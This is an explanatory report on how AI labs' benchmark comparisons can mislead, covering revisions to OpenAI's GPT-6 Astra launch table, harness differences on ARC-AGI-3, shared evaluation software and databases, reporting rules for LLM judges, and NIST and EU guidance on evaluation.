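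OpenAI's table has no adapter score for Sol, so readers can't tell how much of the remaining difference would disappear if both models had the extra memory. The score for Claude Opus 5 may also understate what that model can do. TNW reports that Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level in a harness built by Nvidia. This doesn't show that the two models are equal, since a specialised harness may help more than a general one, but Opus 5 can clearly score higher than 30.2%.

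The launch page also quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who said that Astra had effectively reached human parity because it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That result also came from the adapter. ARC Prize added that it was not claiming Astra was artificial general intelligence, an AI that can learn any skill a person can, and as efficiently.

ARC Prize regards the two harnesses as measuring different things. The standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and the adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now labels and reports both kinds of score.

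By November, the choice of harness could decide which company came first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's results for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in the one adapted for OpenAI's models. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2's score in the standard harness as 79%. Claude therefore leads by about 9 points when both models use the standard harness, but it would trail by 21 in a table built like OpenAI's September one, even though every number in that table would be correct.

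### A launch table that changed after publication

OpenAI changed several other figures on Astra's launch page after publishing it. Forlini, a reporter at Fortune, compared archived copies of the page. The last column below comes from a later copy.

| Score | 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | About 5:20 p.m. | 4 September | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
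| GPT-5.6 Sol, same test | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench on recent flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

In the most striking change, OpenAI lowered the mathematics score of a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, by almost 10 points, then restored it in two steps. Astra's score stayed at 97.6% throughout, so its lead over Claude doubled for a time.

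These percentages correspond to very few problems. Epoch AI lists 43 problems in the revised Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, and has made two of them public. Every score in the table matches a whole number of correct answers out of the remaining 41. Astra's 97.6% is 40 correct answers, and Claude's score went from 36 to 32, then to 34 and back to 36. Two runs of the same model could plausibly differ by four problems, as could two settings for reasoning effort. Even so, a developer needs a rule for choosing which result to publish, preferably one adopted before it sees the scores.

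OpenAI told Forlini that "most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points", depending on the model version, the scaffold and the run. It said it made the fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. This general explanation is believable, but it doesn't identify which runs or settings produced each of Claude's three scores. Forlini notes that OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards, in which case somebody may only have copied a different entry.

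The timing added to the suspicion. OpenAI published the page shortly after 2 p.m., withdrew it, and restored it later that afternoon. It first blamed a software bug, then an internet outage, and finally said it could not disclose the reason but that the benchmark figures were unrelated.

TNW concluded that the changes mostly favoured Astra, but the figures Forlini lists are more evenly divided. Five of the initial changes helped Astra: its hallucination rate fell, the mathematics scores of Claude and Sol both fell, its score on a coding test rose by 0.2 points, and its ARC-AGI-3 score was higher than in a draft sent to journalists. Four helped the models it was compared with: Sol's hallucination rate fell, Sol's ExploitBench score rose, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each gained between 1 and 2 points on HealthBench Professional, a medical test.

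At least one of the favourable changes has an innocent explanation. The draft gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the launch page first raised it to 99.99%. In ARC Prize's table, 98.6% is the adapter score at maximum effort and 99.9% is the score at high effort. OpenAI may have switched to the higher score, which would fit its stated policy of reporting the maximum score at any effort level. Under that policy, a model tested at six effort levels has more chances to get a lucky run than one tested at a single level.

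OpenAI gave two different accounts of Sol's score on ExploitBench, which measures how often a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It told Forlini that it might change the score from 11.5% back to 5.5% because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. The later copy of the page shows 5.5%, but OpenAI says in a footnote that this figure is an artifact of a 300-turn limit that customers using maximum effort would not face. Astra's score of 39% is about seven times Sol's if 5.5% is right, and a little over three times if 11.5% is right.

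The HealthBench figures show how much a self-run baseline can depend on methods described in its footnotes. OpenAI tested the Claude models itself, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. When Claude Fable 5.1 refused a request, OpenAI used an answer from Claude Opus 5 instead. OpenAI disclosed these choices, so another team could try to reproduce the 58.1% it now reports for Fable 5.1 or test how the score changes with another judge.

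Other footnotes show that test conditions differed between columns. On ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, OpenAI removed a six-hour limit for its own two models, though it says they are fast enough for this to make little difference. On FrontierCode, a coding test, it gave Astra an additional instruction to keep its code clean and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI also included results unfavorable to Astra. Even with the additional instruction, Astra scored slightly below Claude Fable 5 on both versions of FrontierCode. On an independent index from Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7.

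Outside experts interpreted the revisions differently. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that companies can quickly re-run tests under different conditions to get better marketing figures, a practice called "benchmaxxing". They also complained that the system card omitted the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without that number, readers can't calculate whether 2% and 4.2% differ by more than chance. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI was not surprised by late changes, because the model, harness and grading often change in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to state what had changed whenever they revised a score.

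On its earlier launch page for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) added a dated note saying that it had updated o3's results on two visual tests to reflect a change in the system prompt. The Astra page has a footnote about the ExploitBench scores but no dated notes on the other revisions. A still later copy of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has another unexplained change. Claude Fable 5's FrontierMath score rose from 87.8% to 90.2%, a difference of one solved problem.

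### Why disputes are a poor sample

Disputed launches can show that a discrepancy occurs and sometimes how. The Maverick case showed that the model on a leaderboard may not be the one available to download. ARC Prize's two runs of Astra are even stronger evidence, because the same organisation tested the same model and changed only the harness. For o3, the model, compute and questions may all have changed at once, and no published experiment separates their effects.

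These cases can't show how often launch comparisons mislead. Suppose developers publish 1,000 comparisons and 30 are misleading. If journalists write about 20 of those 30 and one of the other 970, about 95% of the comparisons in the news will be misleading, compared with 3% of all those published.

Astra's launch table illustrates the problem on a smaller scale. It contains about 150 scores, and Forlini reported changes to eight of them after publication. There would have been little to report about the other 140 or so, although she may not have listed every change, and an unchanged score isn't necessarily correct.

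Selecting disputed cases can also hide problems. Outsiders could challenge o3's score because Epoch AI had the questions, and they could put the ARC-AGI-3 comparison in context because ARC Prize had run the model itself. The changes to the hallucination score were discovered only because somebody had archived the page. But several rows in Astra's table come from OpenAI's internal tests, which other teams can't repeat. A lack of public dispute over an internal test is therefore weak evidence that its results are right.

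To estimate how often published scores can't be reproduced, researchers need to choose which models to check by a rule that doesn't depend on the outcome. Epoch AI came closer to this when it checked one model from each of eight developers on GPQA-Diamond and found no significant gaps. That result is compatible with the three disputes because GPQA-Diamond is a short test with a fixed answer key, while the disputed scores depended on extra computing power, an appealing writing style or the ability to remember earlier reasoning.

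## Proposals for standard test software and reporting

ARC Prize could explain GPT-6 Astra's two scores because it had run both harnesses itself and labelled each result. Most leaderboard claims come with much less information. Developers use different software, run the tests themselves and publish few details about each run, and hardly any rules require otherwise. Researchers, nonprofits and governments have proposed remedies for each of these problems, and several are already in use.

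### Shared test software

Using the same harness removes one reason two teams might get different scores. Five open-source packages help with this, but they standardise different things.

| Package | Developer | What it standardises | What users can still vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM Evaluation Harness | EleutherAI | Prompts, answer extraction and scoring, mainly for short tests | Host, settings, chat template |
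| HELM | Stanford University | Prompts and settings for every model on a leaderboard | Settings in their own runs |
| OLMES | Allen Institute for AI | Wording, worked examples and scoring, mainly for multiple-choice tests | Host and hardware |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | How tasks, scaffolds and scoring fit together, and the log format | Scaffold, judge, settings |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) | Princeton University | Running agents on several benchmarks and recording the cost | Scaffold |

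For multiple-choice tests, OLMES scores each model once by the letter it chooses and once by the probability it gives to each full answer, then keeps the higher score. A similar rule would have helped in the 2023 dispute over MMLU scores. Taking each model's better result from the original code and EleutherAI's harness puts LLaMA 65B ahead of Falcon 40B, 63.6% to 55.8%, and gives the weaker GPT-NeoX 20B 33.3%.

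Inspect leaves more choices to the user. It keeps the questions, scaffold and scoring separate, so an evaluator can replace the judge without changing the questions. This makes it easy to check a claim with another judge, but two teams that both used Inspect may have run quite different tests.

None of the five has become the standard. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 200,000 published results, which were in 31 different formats. Even EleutherAI's harness, HELM and Inspect save their results in mutually incompatible formats.

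### From task file to logged result

EleutherAI's harness is a good example of how such software works. To test a model on GPQA-Diamond, an evaluator starts with a short text file that describes the task. It contains the dataset's name, a prompt template, the generation settings, a rule for extracting answers and a version number. The harness then does the following:

1. It downloads the questions and shuffles each one's four options.
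2. It inserts each question into the template. If the evaluator asks, it also adds worked examples and the model's chat template.
3. It sends the prompts to the model, either through an API or on the evaluator's own computers, and collects the replies.
4. It searches each reply for an answer. On some tests it applies both a strict rule, which accepts only the requested wording, and a looser one.
5. It compares each answer with the key, averages the results and calculates a standard error.
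6. It writes a results file with the scores, the settings, the task's version and a code that identifies the exact version of the software. An optional setting also saves every prompt and reply.

A reply such as "I'd go with (C)" could fail the strict rule and pass the looser one, so one run can produce two scores. Readers can't tell which score a report used if it names only the harness and the benchmark.

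With the saved replies and the scoring code, a second team can repeat the scoring at almost no cost and should get exactly the same number. The team needs much more to run the model again. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the model version, the company hosting it, the exact version of the code, the prompt templates, and the generation and scoring settings. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, also tells evaluators to keep full logs of the model's answers and the judge's verdicts. For an agent, the second team would also need the scaffold, the tools, the test environments, and the limits on time and tokens.

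Following the same instructions may not be enough to reproduce a test result. Batzner and colleagues re-ran three models on 14 HELM tests and compared the results with Stanford's published records, question by question. On one test, the same instructions selected different questions because software that HELM relies on had changed the order of the dataset's rows. A second team should therefore get the list of questions as well as the instructions for choosing them. On another test, about 92% of the individual scores matched, and the researchers attributed the mismatches to randomness in the models' answers.

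### A common harness or each developer's own

A common harness may not suit every model equally well. A model that its developer trained with one set of tools may handle another set badly, and its score will understate what customers can get from it. One example comes from HAL's results on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce the findings of scientific papers. Batzner and colleagues compared two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and Anthropic's Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. One of the models scored much higher with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, and the other scored lower. If two models from the same company do best with different scaffolds, a single scaffold is unlikely to be fair to models from five companies.

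If each developer uses its own harness, however, the score also reflects the skill and money that went into the harness. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, it raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq reported a similar gain for Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle. If a developer used such a harness only for its own model, the resulting advantage might therefore mostly disappear if the rival model had it too.

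Under the international network's guidance, which is a sensible compromise, evaluators should always score every model's answers in the same way but may vary the prompts and settings to find out what each model can do. This rules out using different judges or answer-extraction rules for different models, but it leaves open how much effort each model should get.

One proposal is to report each model's score in both a common harness and its developer's own, as ARC Prize now may for ARC-AGI-3. Suppose model A scores 60% in the common harness and 75% in its developer's, while model B scores 64% and 70%. B leads by 4 points in the common harness, and A leads by 5 when each model uses its developer's harness. A buyer may reasonably care more about the second result. But a table that puts A's 75% beside B's 64% shows an 11-point lead that exists in neither comparison. Reporting both kinds of score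 helps only if somebody tests both models both ways. OpenAI's launch table for Astra gave the adapter score for the new model but only the standard score for the old one.

The other proposal is to give every model the same tuning budget, such as ten prompts each, so that all of them gain about equally from picking the best result. The developer can still start ahead, since it may have already spent months learning which prompts suit its model. A budget in dollars also buys fewer attempts with an expensive model, and how much tuning gets done in a fixed number of hours depends on who does it.

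Tuning also uses up test questions. In its guidance, the network advises evaluators to tune on one set of questions and report results on another, and calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, which on a 500-question test leaves 100 to 150 questions for the score. For a model that scores 70%, the standard error would rise from 2.0 points to between 3.7 and 4.6, and a gap between two typical models would have to reach about 7 to 9 points to be significant, compared with 4 on the full test. Tuning on 100 questions and reporting on 400 would raise the standard error only to 2.3.

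Reporting both scores is better for a launch table because it doesn't require anyone to measure effort. Equal budgets are more useful when a developer runs a rival's model itself and controls the effort spent on both models. The network also advises evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded. If developers published that record for each model, readers could at least see that one model had 30 attempts and the other had a single attempt.

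### Tests that outsiders run

An independent evaluator has less reason to favour one developer. ARC Prize started the ARC Prize Verified programme in November 2025, arguing that the data and prompts behind self-reported scores vary too much for a fair comparison. ARC Prize counts a score as verified only if it ran the test itself on unpublished puzzles.

The programme's policy also limits selective reporting. ARC Prize publishes a score within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of the end of testing if the model was already public, and doesn't let sponsors delay publication. A developer therefore can't hide the scores it dislikes for tested models it has released. For ARC-AGI-3, outsiders can watch a recording of each game the model played.

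Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI test models on a wider range of benchmarks. Like developers, they choose which prompts, scaffolds and judges to use. Artificial Analysis uses a language model to help grade at least three of the nine tests in its current index, and those three make up 30% of the total. Five of the nine tests, with 60% of the weight, are private. This makes it harder for developers to train on the questions, but outsiders can't reproduce most of the index and have to trust Artificial Analysis instead of the developer.

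Outside evaluators may also depend financially on the companies they test. Five AI developers began sponsoring ARC Prize when it launched its Verified programme. ARC Prize discloses its donors, gives them no privileged access to its hidden puzzles, and excludes staff and board members from decisions about companies in which they have an interest. Those rules protect individual scores reasonably well, but the organisation still needs continued funding. OpenAI's funding of Epoch AI's FrontierMath drew more criticism because it was initially secret.

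Lack of access is a harder problem than lack of money. ARC Prize has to send its puzzles to developers' servers, so it requires developers to agree not to keep the data. It also generally limits the verified leaderboard to commercial services with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, because it expects companies with paying customers to be less likely to tune a model to one benchmark. Smaller developers can use a community leaderboard, which ARC Prize doesn't normally verify.

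A limited budget can make the results less precise. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run and caps the cost of that run at $10,000. (The costs it published for Astra exceed that cap at every effort level, unless they cover more than one run.) For open-source submissions on ARC-AGI-2, it accepts a new score only if the results on the public and hidden puzzles are within 3 points of each other. The hidden set has 120 puzzles, so by the usual formula a 50% score has a standard error of 4.6 points. ARC Prize matched the two sets for difficulty, which should reduce the variation, but the rule could still reject sound results by chance.

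Independent evaluators make mistakes too. When Batzner and colleagues re-ran the HELM tests, they found that Stanford's official records for the model Pythia contained empty replies on one reasoning test, all scored as zero. In the new run, Pythia gave real answers and scored low but above zero. The researchers could find this error because Stanford had published the individual replies.

The international network advises evaluators to catch such faults by checking that early results are broadly consistent with developers' published scores and investigating large differences. This is good practice, but it makes the outside score less independent, as it did in CAISI's re-tests. Recording the first result as well as the corrected one would let readers see how much the check changed the score.

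### Shared records of results

A common format for results can show why two tests aren't comparable, though it can't make them comparable. Every Eval Ever, which the EvalEval Coalition of researchers launched in February 2026, stores each result in a file with the same headings: who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the generation settings, the scores, and optionally each question and answer. Software converts results from EleutherAI's harness, HELM and Inspect to this format.

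The database keeps conflicting results side by side. For example, it can hold both of LLaMA 65B's disputed MMLU scores, each labeled with the harness used. In IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, Leshem Choshen, one of the project's leaders, predicts that once everything is in one place, "the discrepancies will come to light."

Some discrepancies come from two measures with the same name. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Batzner and colleagues calculated it for Llama 2 7B with two programs and got 5.47 and 8.79. The model's total error was the same, but one program divided it by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words. A developer that copied the higher figure for a rival model and used the other program for its own could report a large improvement even if the two models were equally good.

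By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Hugging Face, which hosts the database, launched a service called Community Evals in February. The EvalEval Coalition's guide, *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, explains how to make a score appear on a model's page with a link to the full record. The link puts the details where people choosing a model might look for them, if the evaluator recorded them.

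Evaluators usually don't report all the basic details of how they ran a test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 102,000 public results from the database and other sources. They checked for a minimal set of details: the temperature and the maximum length of a reply, plus the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits for tests of agents. At least one of these was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

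| Detail | Share of results without it | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum length of a reply | 95.6% | Reuel and colleagues |
| Temperature | 93.9% | Reuel and colleagues |
| Evaluation plan and limits, agent tests only | 100% | Reuel and colleagues |
| Company or platform that served the model | 98% | Batzner and colleagues |

These figures describe public leaderboards more than capability reports. Developers were most often the only source on agent benchmarks, and even there they were the only source for just about 15% of model-benchmark pairs. A smaller comparison of 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported is a better guide to capability reports. On average, the developers' records contained 0.0% of the basic details, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders' records.

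The developers' zero measures only what reached the database, so settings disclosed in a footnote or a separate PDF may be missing. Google's method notes and OpenAI's footnotes, for example, name some scaffolds and judges. But a reader who sees only the copied score doesn't get those details, and the outsiders' 16.6% is poor too. The survey's standard is also low, since a result could pass without a random seed or any description of the hardware.

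Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so most scores have no second measurement to compare with. Of 181 groups of results that came from more than one organisation, 94 contained results that differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold. The threshold does not account for random variation, and people may be more likely to re-test scores they doubt, so this does not show that half of all scores would change by that much if re-tested.

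### Reporting rules for judges and what they cost

Ayyagari and Yorke both propose reporting rules based on their experiments with judges. Ayyagari asks leaderboards to

- run each judge at least five times on the same answers;
- publish the flip rate with a confidence interval, and report separately how many items waver and how often the verdicts on those items change;
- state which neighbouring ranks the test can separate;
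- give results from more than one judge.

Yorke is more concerned with evaluations that use individual verdicts, for example to flag unsafe answers. She recommends choosing a few reasonable alternative sets of instructions for the judge in advance and running each at least twice. The evaluator should report which alternatives it tried, how much each changed the total and the individual outcomes, and how much both changed when it repeated the same instructions. If the alternatives are not chosen in advance, a developer could pick ones that barely affect its lead.

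The rules are cheap to follow on a 500-prompt test. If the judge compares one model's saved answers with a reference model's and sees each pair in both orders, one run takes 1,000 verdicts. Ayyagari spent about $33 on two pilot experiments with 3,700 verdicts, or about 0.9 cents per verdict. One pilot judge was inexpensive and the other used very little reasoning, so the last column assumes a price ten times higher.

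| Procedure | Runs | Verdicts | Cost at 0.9 cents | Cost at 9 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, as is common now | 1 | 1,000 | $9 | $90 |
| Ayyagari's rules with two judges | 10 | 10,000 | $90 | $900 |
| Yorke's rules with three alternatives, two runs of each set-up | 8 | 8,000 | $72 | $720 |
| Both sets of rules | 16 | 16,000 | $144 | $1,440 |

The last row needs only 16 runs because the five standard runs of the main judge serve both purposes. For a leaderboard of ten models, the combined cost would be about $1,440 at the lower price and $14,400 at the higher one. The evaluator can work out which ranks are separable by resampling its saved verdicts, without collecting more. These estimates exclude staff time and the cost of producing the models' answers, which for agents can far exceed the cost of judging them.

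An evaluator with less money should cut repeat runs before cutting the second judge. Repeating a run mainly measures random changes, which largely cancel out in a model's total, while a different judge can change the order of two models. Three runs can also be enough to estimate the flip rate. Yorke's figure of 21.2% came from three runs and had a 95% confidence interval of 18.4% to 24.1%.

Neither set of rules can show that the judge is right. To test that, the international network recommends comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. This is probably the most useful check developers could add to a self-judged comparison, but it is also the only expensive one. If an expert charges $60 an hour and takes ten minutes per answer, marking 100 answers from each of two models would cost $2,000, more than all the judge runs at either price.

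### Official guidance

Most government guidance on these questions is new and voluntary. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI, published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period ended on 31 March, and the international network's guidance still cited the draft in July.

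The network's own document is more practical, but it is written for outside evaluators, not developers. It also does not explain how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents.

NIST's report AI 800-3 covers statistical uncertainty and illustrates its method with 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond. A broader NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), was open for comment until 6 October. NIST has also drafted templates for public documents about models and datasets, with comments due by 16 September, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*. Standard templates could make it easier to notice when a developer has left something out.

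NIST has also begun to organise tests through its AI Technology Evaluation programme, which gives developers data that their models haven't seen and scores them all in the same way. Defense One (2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that the first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme therefore can't yet check the claims about coding, reasoning and office work that fill most launch tables.

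The European Union has gone further for safety tests. According to the network's guidance, the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to run reproducible evaluations and show that the results are valid both within the test and outside it. The chapter covers assessments of serious risks, so it would not normally apply to a launch table that ranks models on coding.
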